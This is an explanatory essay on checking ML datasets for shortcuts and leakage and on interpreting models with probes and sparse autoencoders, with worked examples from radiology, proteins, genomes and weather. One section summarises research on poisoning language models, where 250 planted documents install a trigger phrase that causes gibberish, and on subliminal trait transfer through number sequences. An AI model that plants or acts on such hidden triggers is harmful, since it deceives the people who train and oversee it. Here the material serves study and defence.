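Suppose two hospitals each send the vendor 1,000 scans, with the hospital's own mark printed in the corner of each scan. Hospital A is a specialist centre, and 80 per cent of its scans come from patients with the disease. Hospital B does routine screening, and 20 per cent of its scans come from patients with the disease. A datasheet for this collection could look exemplary, with two named hospitals, equal numbers of scans from each, and disease in exactly half of the scans.

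A model that reads only the mark calls every scan from A diseased and every scan from B healthy. It is right about 800 scans from each, or 80 per cent overall. With equal numbers of scans and disease shares p_A and p_B,

accuracy = ½ · p_A + ½ · (1 − p_B)

Where half of each hospital's patients have the disease, the model's accuracy is 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. The vendor would not notice the problem by holding back a random fifth of the scans as a test set, because those 400 scans have roughly the same disease rate at each hospital as the rest. Separate accuracy figures for each hospital would not reveal it either, since both are 80 per cent even though the model is wrong about all 200 healthy patients at A and all 200 diseased patients at B.

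A model can learn to rely on the mark even when the lungs are in full view. Suppose the lungs show a real sign of the disease, present in 75 per cent of diseased patients and 25 per cent of healthy ones. A model that uses only the sign is right 75 per cent of the time, which is less often than a model that uses only the mark. Using both doesn't improve accuracy. At A, the odds of disease are 4 to 1 before considering the sign. If the sign is absent, they fall by a factor of three, to 4 to 3, so "diseased" is still the better guess. At B, the odds of disease are only 3 to 4 even when the sign is present, so "healthy" is still the better guess. The rule that makes the fewest mistakes on these data therefore ignores the lungs. A model that outputs probabilities would still learn the sign and assign a higher probability of disease when it is present, but its diagnoses would follow the mark.

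What the checks turn up depends partly on whether anyone recorded which hospital each scan came from:

| Check | With hospital names | Without hospital names |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates and related items | Nothing, if each patient has one scan | Nothing |
| What else varies with the label | 80% disease at A, 20% at B | Only indirect signs, such as the make of scanner |
| Training with the lungs blacked out | 80% accuracy instead of 50% | The same |
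| Testing on a new source | About 50%, if half its patients are diseased | The same, if the source really is new |

The vendor would also need the names to make an easy repair, which is to train the model on 200 diseased and 200 healthy scans from each hospital, 800 in all, so that the mark no longer predicts disease.

### Duplicates and related items

Exact copies are easy to find, because a computer can reduce each file to a short fingerprint and compare the fingerprints. Finding cropped or recompressed copies requires a measure of similarity and someone to look at the closest pairs. Related items are harder still to find, because two scans of one patient can look different but share details that a network can pick up, such as an old fracture. The usual remedy is to split the data by patient, so that all of a patient's scans go into either the training set or the test set.

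Failing to do this is a form of leakage, which means training a model on information that would not be available in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 papers in which researchers had documented such mistakes in their own fields. In total, these researchers had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan's running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. The papers were not a random sample, so these counts don't show what share of all papers have leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their count a lower bound, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

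Kapoor and Narayanan looked more closely at papers on predicting civil wars. Of the twelve that came with complete code and data, four claimed that complex models clearly beat logistic regression, a much older and simpler method. The researchers found errors in only these four. After they corrected the errors, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the fourth.

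Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025) show in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation* how large the effect of related items can be. They reviewed 101 papers that tried to recognise emotions from one public collection of brain-wave recordings. Each recording lasts a minute, and researchers often cut it into segments to get more data. In 58 of the papers, the researchers appear to have divided the segments at random between training and test sets, so pieces of the same recording ended up in both.

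Khan and colleagues then made the same mistake on purpose. Their classifier gives a test segment the majority label of the five training segments most like it, which will often come from the same minute of recording. Accuracy was about 53 per cent with whole recordings, over 90 per cent with six segments per recording, and nearly 100 per cent with 60. When they kept all the segments of a recording together in either the training set or the test set, accuracy stayed at around 52 per cent.

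Brain scans have the same problem, because one scan consists of many slices. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes a comparison by Yagis and colleagues on a single dataset. Accuracy was 94 per cent when they split the data by slice and 66 per cent when they split by person. Sometimes researchers have the information needed for a proper split but don't use it. A popular malaria dataset contains images of 27,558 blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. According to *MalariaNet* (2026), researchers usually split it cell by cell, although every file name identifies the slide.

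Reviews disagree about how common the mistake still is. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs* (2026) found that only four of 16 publications on dental X-rays confirmed that they split their data by patient. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* (2026) rated 85 of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. The two reviews cover different fields, and the second relied on the studies' own descriptions of how they handled data, so some of the 85 may have leaks that are visible only in their code.

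Some leaks matter more than others. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, compared the AUCs of clean and leaky versions of the same procedures on 2,047 datasets. Rescaling the data before splitting them and similar slips changed the AUC by 0.005 or less, although textbooks often warn against such rescaling. Using the test set to choose among several models raised the AUC by 0.040 on average. Reporting the best of ten random seeds, the numbers that set a training run's random choices, raised it by 0.045, but this effect vanished in datasets of 5,000 rows or more. Copies of test items in the training set raised the AUC most for models that can fit individual items closely, such as decision trees, and added more than 0.07 in extreme settings.

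Roth's datasets were all tables, so the results may not carry over to images or text. Steps that Roth found harmless on average can also still cause errors in a particular paper. One of the four civil war papers went wrong through such a step, filling in missing values for the training and test data together.

### What else varies with the label

The vendor can measure how well each recorded property predicts the label on its own. In the example, the hospital alone predicts it with 80 per cent accuracy. The make of scanner, the date, the patient's age and sex, the position of the body and the size of the image file are worth checking in the same way.

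A variable can be strongly associated with the outcome and still be legitimate to use. Age, for example, predicts many diseases, and a doctor would use it. Kapoor and Narayanan leave it to people who know the subject to decide which variables are legitimate. They cite a study that plainly chose wrongly, predicting high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it.

In the worst case, the source completely determines the label. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest radiographs. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of dataset behind those results. It combined 112,120 radiographs of patients without COVID-19, all from a single American hospital, with 408 radiographs of patients with COVID-19, which other researchers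 had collected from figures in scientific papers and from websites. In the formula for the two hospitals, p_A = 1 and p_B = 0, so a model that recognised only the source would score 100 per cent. Balancing the data within each source was impossible because neither source had both kinds of patient.

A property that nobody recorded may still be measurable from the images. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers that respond to one property, such as the sharpness or contrast of an image. If such a "detective" can tell COVID-19 scans from the others in a dataset, a model trained on that dataset could use the property as a shortcut. The paper reports sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, and none in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A clean result covers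 only the properties that someone built a detective for, so the sharpness and contrast detectives could both miss a hospital's mark.

### Removing the relevant part

The next check can reveal a shortcut that nobody has guessed. The vendor blacks out the lungs in every scan, trains a new model on what is left, and tests it on other scans with the lungs blacked out. If half the patients are diseased and the model scores well above 50 per cent, something outside the lungs predicts the label. In the two-hospital example, the new model would score 80 per cent even if nobody knew the data came from two hospitals.

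In 2020, Maguolo and Nanni checked what classifiers could learn from COVID-19 radiographs. They blacked out the centre of each image, which removed most of the lungs, and classifiers trained on the rest got results similar to those with whole images.

Khan and colleagues went further and used recordings that contained no brain activity. They fitted a 64-channel EEG cap to a watermelon, recorded it for over an hour, cut out 40 one-minute recordings and labelled them at random. The labels had no relation to the recordings, yet splitting the segments at random again produced high accuracy. Using the test data to choose the classifier's settings also raised the score, from 50.5 to 77.6 per cent. A laboratory can run a similar check by shuffling its labels and repeating its whole procedure. If accuracy stays above chance, the procedure leaks information.

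A high score on scans with the lungs blacked out does not by itself show that the data contain a shortcut. Real signs of illness can lie outside the lungs, and if the black patch follows the outline of the lungs, its shape may reveal something about the patient. The check also tests only what a model could have learned, so the vendor's finished program may not rely on a shortcut even if one is available. The radiologist could run that program on blacked-out scans, but its answers would be hard to interpret because it never trained on such images. She would do better to make a small, realistic change, such as replacing one hospital's mark with the other's, and see whether the program's answer changes.

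### Data from a new source

DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks both on images from a new source and by making small changes to images. They trained networks on one dataset, then tested them on a second from the Valencia region of Spain. The second dataset had 96,270 radiographs from before the pandemic or without COVID-19, and 1,596 from patients with the disease. The networks lost half their predictive performance on it. The team had expected the Spanish data to contain fewer shortcuts, because all the images came from one region and one research group had published them. But networks trained on the Spanish data also performed poorly when tested on the first dataset.

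A drop like this can have innocent causes. Images from scientific papers might show unusually clear cases of COVID-19, while some of the Spanish patients tested positive but had normal-looking lungs. To check this, the team counted a Spanish radiograph as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, and the drop remained. Simpler models did no better.

To find out what the networks were using, the team mapped the regions of each image that most affected the prediction. The maps often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, which differed in style between the sources. The team then swapped these letters between one COVID-19 image and one healthy image. The predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the COVID-19 image and rose by a factor of about a million for the healthy one. The team also swapped random patches of the same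 size 1,000 times, and these swaps rarely or never had as large an effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds sharply.

Even the accuracy that a model keeps on data from a new source may come partly from shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or the reverse, about as well in new hospitals as in old ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 in both places, a model that relies on recognising men will keep some of its accuracy. The team concluded that genuine signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

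Accuracy at the new source also depends on the proportion of patients there who are diseased. Suppose the model that reads only marks is tested on scans from Hospital C, whose mark looks like A's. It will classify every patient as diseased. If 80 per cent of C's patients are diseased, its accuracy will again be 80 per cent, and someone who looked only at accuracy would think it had passed. But its AUC would be 0.5, because it ranks C's diseased patients no higher than C's healthy ones.

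Later data from the same place can serve as a new source when conditions have changed. Roth compared random splits with splits by date and found that the random splits overstated the AUC by an average of 0.023 in 14 datasets with genuine timestamps. A random split mixes old and new cases, so it can't show how well a model will perform on next year's cases.

### Proteins and ligands

Programs that predict how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein are unusually good for testing memorisation. The structures they trained on are in a public archive, so anyone can measure how closely a new case resembles the training data.

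Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, tested four such programs, AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1, on 2,600 complexes. The archive had released all of them after 30 September 2021, the programs' training cut-off. For each complex, the team searched the training data for the most similar case, using the score

similarity = pocket coverage × ligand overlap

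Pocket coverage is the share of the protein's binding pocket that the two complexes have in common. Ligand overlap measures how closely the two ligands match in shape, position and chemistry. The similarity score is the product of the two, so a training complex with 80 per cent pocket coverage and 50 per cent ligand overlap scores 40 out of 100. A familiar pocket with an unfamiliar ligand pose (the ligand's position and shape in the pocket) therefore counts as unfamiliar.

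A prediction counted as a success if the ligand was on average within 2 ångströms (roughly the width of an atom) of its true position and its contacts with the protein were also accurate. All four programs succeeded less often as similarity to the training data fell. They usually predicted the protein's structure and the pocket's location well, but had difficulty placing a ligand in a way the training data had not covered.

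To test whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, the team took each protein in its true bound shape and used a conventional physics-based program to put the ligand back in. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar cases were not physically harder. The team also tried copying the most similar training complex by fitting the new ligand into the old one's position. For familiar complexes, this came close to AlphaFold 3, especially when the team judged only the ligand's position. The comparison favors copying, because the team used the true answer to choose which complex to copy. Still, it shows how much of the score on familiar complexes a method could achieve without any general knowledge of binding.

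More data of the same kind did not help much. Boltz-2 trained on structures released up to June 2023, which added over 25,000 archive entries. More of the test complexes resembled something in its training data, but Boltz-2 did no better than Boltz-1 on the complexes that didn't. Walters, in *We Still Haven’t Found What We’re Looking For*, points to a similar drop in accuracy in two newer programs, PEARL and a preview of OpenFold3.

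Some evidence is more favourable. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* tested programs on 557 ligands that bind to one coronavirus protein, using structures determined after the training cut-offs. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 each placed more than half of the ligands within 2 ångströms. Morehead and Cheng (2024) found that programs of this type generally beat older methods, although AlphaFold 3 still had difficulty with new binding poses. These results are compatible with those of Škrinjar and colleagues, because a program can be useful on hundreds of new ligands in one pocket and still do worse the less a complex resembles its training data.

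The study also shows that a cut-off date does not ensure that test cases differ much from the training data. About 75 per cent of the ligands in the new complexes had a similarity above 50 to something in the training data, as did 87 per cent of the complexes in an earlier benchmark that many developers used. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a download page for the new benchmark, offers a version with 2,073 complexes that leaves out ligands common in the training data. Even in this version, only 76 complexes are in the least familiar group, with a similarity below 20, compared with 477 in the most familiar group. An average over all of them would mostly measure performance on familiar cases.

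A chemist with a new ligand should therefore look up the closest complex in the archive before she relies on a prediction. The prediction deserves much less trust if nothing is close, and even if something is, she still has to check whether the program merely repeated it. In one case, all four programs gave part of a ligand the wrong mirror-image form, although the input specified the right one, and Škrinjar and colleagues suspect that the programs were copying a similar training complex. The programs' own scores offer limited help, since picking the top-ranked of 25 predictions was usually not much better than picking one at random.

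### When a few hundred documents matter

All these checks work best on regularities that appear in much of the data. A model can also learn something from a tiny part of the data without any effect on its test score.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied data poisoning, in which someone plants documents in the training data to change how a model behaves. They trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. The planted documents taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The attack worked with 250 documents at every size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, these 250 made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text. Before this result, it had seemed reasonable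 to expect that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to affect.

Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to turn up the 250 planted documents. If the other documents were about as long as the planted ones, the largest model's training set would contain roughly 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1.6 per cent chance of finding even one planted document. An ordinary test set would not reveal the change either, because it wouldn't contain the phrase.

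The experiment tested only a simple behaviour, and its largest model was small by current standards. The team did not test whether the change would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In a related experiment, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, and continued training on clean text gradually weakened this effect. However, when the team added planted examples during fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training on narrower data, their number still mattered more than their percentage.

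A developer could therefore describe 99.99 per cent of the text accurately and still leave out everything that produced a particular behaviour. But the finding concerns documents that someone wrote to produce that behaviour, so it doesn't show that any 250 web pages will have a noticeable effect.

### Traits in meaningless data

Even reading every item in the training data might not reveal everything a model could learn from it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a trait from another through data that seem unrelated to the trait. In one example, they instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They threw out any reply that contained anything except properly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes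 shared the teacher's preference.

The effect depends heavily on the conditions. Cloud and colleagues did not find it when teacher and student came from different base models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models and traced it to the method of fine-tuning. LoRA, a popular and cheap method, leaves the original weights W₀ alone and adds a correction made of two thin matrices:

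W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

α sets the size of the correction. The rank r, which is the number of columns in B and rows in A, limits how complicated the correction can be. Nief and colleagues found that traits passed from teacher to student best at intermediate ranks. One student model named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time before training. After it trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the figure was 1 per cent at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512. The effect disappeared when training could change all the weights.

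Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The figure of 50.4 per cent applied when the student had the same system prompt in training and testing. With no system prompt in the test, it fell to 12.9 per cent. Some animals, such as dolphins, didn't transfer at all, and neither did any trait in the experiments with Llama 3.1.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of LoRA, which is well supported for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues got their most reliable results with OpenAI's models, through a fine-tuning service whose method OpenAI doesn't disclose, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the same explanation applies to those results.

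A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on another model's output should record which model produced the data, what instructions that model had, and whether the two models share a base model. It should then test the fine-tuned model with the system prompt used in training and with others, since a trait may appear only with the training prompt.

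## Matching a model's components to features of the world

The checks on the data show what the scan program could have learned. An engineer has to examine its components to find out what it did learn, working out which respond to tumours and which to ribs or a hospital's mark.

### Why single neurons seldom have one meaning

The obvious first step is to collect the inputs that activate a neuron most and look for something they have in common, but often they seem to share nothing. Researchers found a neuron in a small language model that was active in academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Another, in an early image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They call such neurons polysemantic.

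The usual explanation is superposition. A network that has more features to represent than it has neurons gives each feature a combination of neurons, and each neuron takes part in many combinations. Suppose three neurons in the scan program behave like this:

| In the scan | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood vessel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge of a rib | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tumour | 0 | 1 | 1 |

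An engineer who studied only neuron 1 would find that it responds to vessels and ribs, and might give up on interpreting it. The pattern across all three neurons is much clearer. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs, so in principle it could represent far more features than it has neurons by using a different pair for each. Superposition works only if few features are present at once, because otherwise they get mixed up. With four neurons, for example, a feature on neurons 1 and 2 together with one on 3 and 4 produces the same activations as a feature on 1 and 3 together with one on 2 and 4.

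This was the standard account until October 2026, when Cammarata, who had helped propose superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks have one main job. The argument is based on image and language models, but in the protein and weather models that scientists have examined, single neurons have matched known features poorly.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations to predict a labelled feature. The engineer needs scans on which a radiologist has marked the tumours. She runs each scan through the program, records the activations a₁ to aₙ of one layer, and fits

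p = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

Here p is the estimated probability of a tumour, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The program's own weights stay fixed. Training changes only the probe's weights w and its constant b, so as to lower the average of

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 for a scan with a tumour and 0 for one without.

For the three neurons in the table, a probe with weights −4, 4 and 4 and b = −4 would detect tumours. A tumour gives −4·0 + 4·1 + 4·1 − 4 = 4, and σ(4) is 0.98. A vessel, a rib or a scan with none of the three gives −4, and σ(−4) is 0.02. No single neuron could make this distinction, because neuron 1 is inactive for both tumours and empty scans, neuron 2 responds equally to tumours and vessels, and neuron 3 responds equally to tumours and ribs. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic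 Interpretability Techniques* describes an even simpler probe, which uses the direction of the average activation over many cases where the feature is present.

Rare features need an adjustment. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, looked for tropical cyclones inside GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather-forecasting model. They had about 10,000 locations without a cyclone for every location with one, so a probe that always answered "no cyclone" would have had a very low average loss. They averaged the loss over the two groups separately and gave each average half the weight:

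L = −½ · mean of log p (cyclone) − ½ · mean of log(1 − p) (no cyclone)

A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about the feature, but the model may not use that information. A probe can also learn shortcuts from its own labelled data. If most of the labelled tumours came from Hospital A, the engineer's tumour probe may be detecting the hospital's mark instead of tumours.

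### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only features that someone has thought of and labelled, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to represent the model's activations using only a few active units, called latents, out of a large number. It works in two steps, both trained to lower a loss.

1. The encoder turns the list of activations v into a longer list of latents z:

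   z = ReLU(W_enc(v − b) + c)

   W_enc is a matrix with one row per latent, b and c are constants, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero.

2. The decoder tries to rebuild the original activations from the latents:

   v̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

   Each dⱼ is that latent's direction, a fixed pattern across the model's neurons.

The loss measures how badly the rebuilding went and adds a penalty for using the latents:

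L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_m|)

Without the penalty there would be a trivial solution, in which each neuron gets a latent that copies it and the remaining latents do nothing. The rebuilding would be perfect and nobody would learn anything from it. The penalty makes this solution expensive. Take the blood vessel, with activations (1, 1, 0). Two latents that copied neurons 1 and 2 would each have an activation of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. One latent whose direction points halfway between the two neurons needs an activation of √2, so its penalty is only about 1.41λ. If vessels are common in the data, training will tend to produce a latent for them. (All directions must have the same length for this to work. Otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.)

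A larger λ leaves fewer latents active and makes the reconstruction less accurate. MacMillan and Ouellette instead limited the number of active latents directly, by keeping the k largest and setting the rest to zero. At each point on GraphCast's map of the globe, their autoencoder turned 512 activations into 4,096 latents, of which at most 32 were active.

Nothing in the loss refers to vessels, cyclones or anything else in the world, so someone has to look at what activates a latent and propose a meaning. In 2023 this approach looked very promising for language models. In Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents, which responded to things like legal language, Hebrew text and DNA sequences. An evaluator who didn't know which were which rated the latents much easier to interpret than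 the neurons.

### Scoring a match

Science has an advantage here, because many fields have databases of labelled examples to compare latents with. Suppose biologists have annotated 300 amino acids in a set of proteins as parts of binding sites. A latent fires on 200 amino acids, and 150 of these are among the 300. Then

precision = 150/200 = 0.75

recall = 150/300 = 0.5

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75/1.25 = 0.6

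Precision is the share of the latent's firings that fall on annotated amino acids, and recall is the share of annotated amino acids that the latent fires on. The F1 score is high only if both are high.

Whether 0.6 is a good score depends on how common the feature is. A latent that fired on every amino acid would score 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of amino acids that have the feature. If 300 out of 10,000 amino acids are in binding sites, that score is about 0.06, so 0.6 is impressive. If half of the amino acids had the feature, the same latent would score 0.67, which is higher than 0.6.

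A latent's score depends on what counts as finding a feature. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, describe a latent that fires on two particular positions in a family of enzymes called tyrosine recombinases. It never fired outside the annotated regions, but those regions are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 score would have been about 0.02. They instead counted a region as found if the latent fired anywhere in it, which raised recall to 1. This seems reasonable for a latent that picks out one part of a region, but it is generous. Suppose 300 amino acids form 50 binding sites, and a latent with a precision of 0.75 fires on half of the amino acids and in 45 of the sites. Counting sites instead of amino acids would raise its recall from 0.5 to 0.9 and its F1 from 0.6 to 0.82.

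### The best of thousands

Simon and Zou compared 10,240 latents in each layer of their model with 433 annotated concepts. They tried five thresholds for how high a latent's activation must be to count as firing. These combinations give about 22 million scores per layer, and some will be high by chance.

Suppose a meaningless latent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 0.5 on a rare feature with few annotated examples. Among 10,240 such latents, about ten will score that high, and the chance of at least one is over 99.99 per cent. A researcher who reported only the best latent would therefore almost always report a false match.

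Choosing latents on one set of proteins and scoring them on another guards against chance matches. Each of the ten latents that matched by chance has the same 1 in 1,000 probability of matching on the new proteins, so the probability that any of them matches twice is about 1 per cent. Simon and Zou split 50,000 proteins into halves and counted a match only if it scored above 0.5 on both. The 1 per cent figure holds only if the two sets are independent. If close relatives of a protein are in both, a latent that matches by chance on one set may also do so on the other, just as a test score can be inflated when slices of one patient's scan are in both the training and test sets.

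Researchers need baselines to detect matches that are real but trivial, because held-out data can't reveal them. Baselines are the scores that simpler or meaningless components get on the same test. One baseline uses the model's original neurons. Another repeats the whole procedure on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. Any match that also appears in that network comes from the input data or the method.

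### Proteins

Simon and Zou studied a small version of ESM-2, a language model that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. This version has six layers of 320 neurons. For each layer, they trained 20 autoencoders with different settings on 5 million sequences and kept the one whose latents best matched the annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database of proteins that curators have reviewed.

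In the best layer, 2,548 latents matched a concept in both halves of the data. The matches covered up to 143 concepts, such as binding sites and zinc fingers. At most 46 neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered 15 concepts. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and repeated the process, hundreds of latents matched single types of amino acid, but none matched any of the more complex biological concepts.

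About 25 per cent of the latents matched a concept, compared with 14 per cent of the neurons. The difference between the raw counts, 2,548 and 46, is much larger because there were 32 times as many latents as neurons. The increase in the number of concepts matched, from 15 to 143, is better evidence, although having more latents also increases the chance of matching more concepts. The shuffled model is the most convincing control because it had the same number of latents but contained no biological information.

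Across all layers, Swiss-Prot concepts labelled fewer than 20 per cent of the latents. Simon and Zou also gave a general-purpose language model, Claude, examples of proteins that activated a latent to different degrees and asked it for a description. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the latent. Over 1,200 latents, the median correlation between predicted and actual activation was 0.72. The accuracy of these predictions was almost unrelated to how well the latent matched Swiss-Prot concepts (the correlation was 0.11), so many latents without a label may still respond to something that can be described in words.

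Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the database. One latent fired on a conserved position in a pattern called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had that label in Swiss-Prot, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. A different latent suggested unannotated binding sites for a sugar compound and for magnesium in some bacterial enzymes. Simon and Zou say these sites still need validation.

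In 2025, Gujral, Bafna and colleagues published a study of the same family of models in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They matched latents to the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do, so they too compared the latents with existing knowledge.

### Genomes

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on 9 trillion base pairs of DNA. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models, points out that nobody can tell what a DNA sequence means by glancing at it. Researchers therefore can't label Evo 2's latents by eye, so annotations matter even more than they do for protein models.

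The best-known match is for prophages, viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues found that latent 19,746 was associated with prophages across many kinds of bacteria. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark paper by outside researchers, later tested the latent on every genome in its test set. In some genomes the latent fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it fired all over the genome or only on a few stretches unrelated to prophages.

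The team then used the latent to detect prophages. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing, averaged 0.636. A neural network classifier that used Evo 2's activations scored 0.680. The latent did surprisingly well for a single unit that nobody had trained to find prophages, but the classifier's higher score suggests that the latent doesn't contain everything Evo 2 has encoded about them.

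Published labels cover very little of the dictionary. *A systematic assessment of machine learning for structural variant filtering* compares its own Evo 2 latents with 15 biologically relevant ones from earlier work. The prophage latent is number 19,746, so that dictionary must have had roughly 20,000 latents or more, and 15 would be less than 0.1 per cent of them. People picked out and described these 15, so the small share doesn't show that the rest can't be explained.

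### Weather

GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. MacMillan and Ouellette trained autoencoders on its activations, mostly from the eighth of its 16 layers, for 40 years of weather. They checked the autoencoders' latents against maps from 2019 to 2021 on which volunteers had outlined tropical cyclones.

The best latent had an F1 score of 0.48. The best single neuron scored 0.01, and a latent that was always on would score about 0.0002 because cyclones are so rare in these data. The best latent fired in all the major ocean basins where cyclones form and followed individual storms, including Hurricane Ida in 2021. MacMillan and Ouellette counted points at the blurred edge of an outline as having no cyclone, so a latent that covered a whole storm would have lost some precision there. The comparison with neurons shows that no single neuron detects cyclones, but each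 probe could use only one neuron. A probe on all 512 together might have done as well as the latent or better.

Two other latents rose and fell over the year with the extent of sea ice in the Arctic and the Antarctic. Sea ice is not among GraphCast's inputs or outputs, so MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the model infers it from the weather. They add that they have shown only a correlation. Seasonal correlations are easy to find, since two smooth yearly cycles a month apart still have a correlation of cos 30°, or 0.87. Any latent that tracked the seasons at high latitudes would therefore seem to track the ice.

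MacMillan and Ouellette also found latents that fired on the points of GraphCast's internal grid regardless of the weather. These latents have a clear meaning, but they reflect the model's design rather than the weather. An autoencoder trained on a GraphCast with random weights also produced latents with daily and yearly cycles, because the weather itself has these cycles. Its most active latents mainly fired in particular regions, while those from the trained model looked more like weather patterns. The researchers made this comparison by eye. They searched for particular phenomena instead of labelling all 4,096 latents, so most have no label.

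None of these studies reports an unlabelled latent that led to a confirmed discovery about proteins, genomes or the weather. The Nudix case comes closest, but biologists already knew that motif. Outside these three fields, Goodfire says it has found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by interpreting another company's model of epigenetic data, which concern chemical marks on DNA. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) repeats the company's claim that this is the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model. If so, the finding is an important precedent for interpreting models to make discoveries, but it doesn't show that unlabelled latents are likely to yield them.

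### How matching goes wrong

One feature may be spread over many latents. In the protein model, 2,548 latents matched 143 concepts, or about 18 latents per concept. Sometimes these latents capture real distinctions within a feature. Three latents in one group fired on different parts of the binding site of kinases, a large family of enzymes. In another group, one latent identified one kind of barrel-shaped protein almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.998, while two others, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, responded to barrel shapes more broadly.

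The penalty itself causes a more awkward kind of splitting. Suppose a model represents a zinc-binding site with two perpendicular directions, one for "binding site" and one for "zinc". Using two latents would incur a penalty of 2λ, while a single "zinc-binding site" latent that combined both directions would incur 1.41λ. The same reduction produced the useful latent for blood vessels. Training therefore favours the combined latent, and the general "binding site" latent stops firing on zinc sites, which researchers call absorption. If 100 of the 300 annotated amino acids bind zinc, the general latent can't have a recall above 0.67, and anyone who assumed it detected all binding sites would wrongly conclude that the model fails to recognise the zinc ones.

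Latents also depend on choices unrelated to the model under study. The structural-variant study tried 31 configurations, with 2,048 to 32,768 latents and 4 to 128 of them active, before settling on one. A different choice would have given a different dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a 2025 paper, reports that results vary even with identical settings. An engineer who has found a latent for tumours should therefore train the autoencoder a few more times from different random starts. If the latent doesn't reappear, it probably reflects the autoencoder more than the scan program.

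*Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026), which studies a weather model called SONNY, attributes dead latents, duplicates and latents that mix several physical mechanisms to the simple design of the autoencoder's standard encoder. With a more flexible encoder, 95.2 per cent of the latents were in use, though researchers must still work out what each one means.

The most troubling result is that automated interpretability scores did not distinguish trained language models from randomly initialised ones, which have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders on both kinds of model. The metrics work much like Simon and Zou's test with Claude, in which a language model describes a latent and then predicts when it fires.

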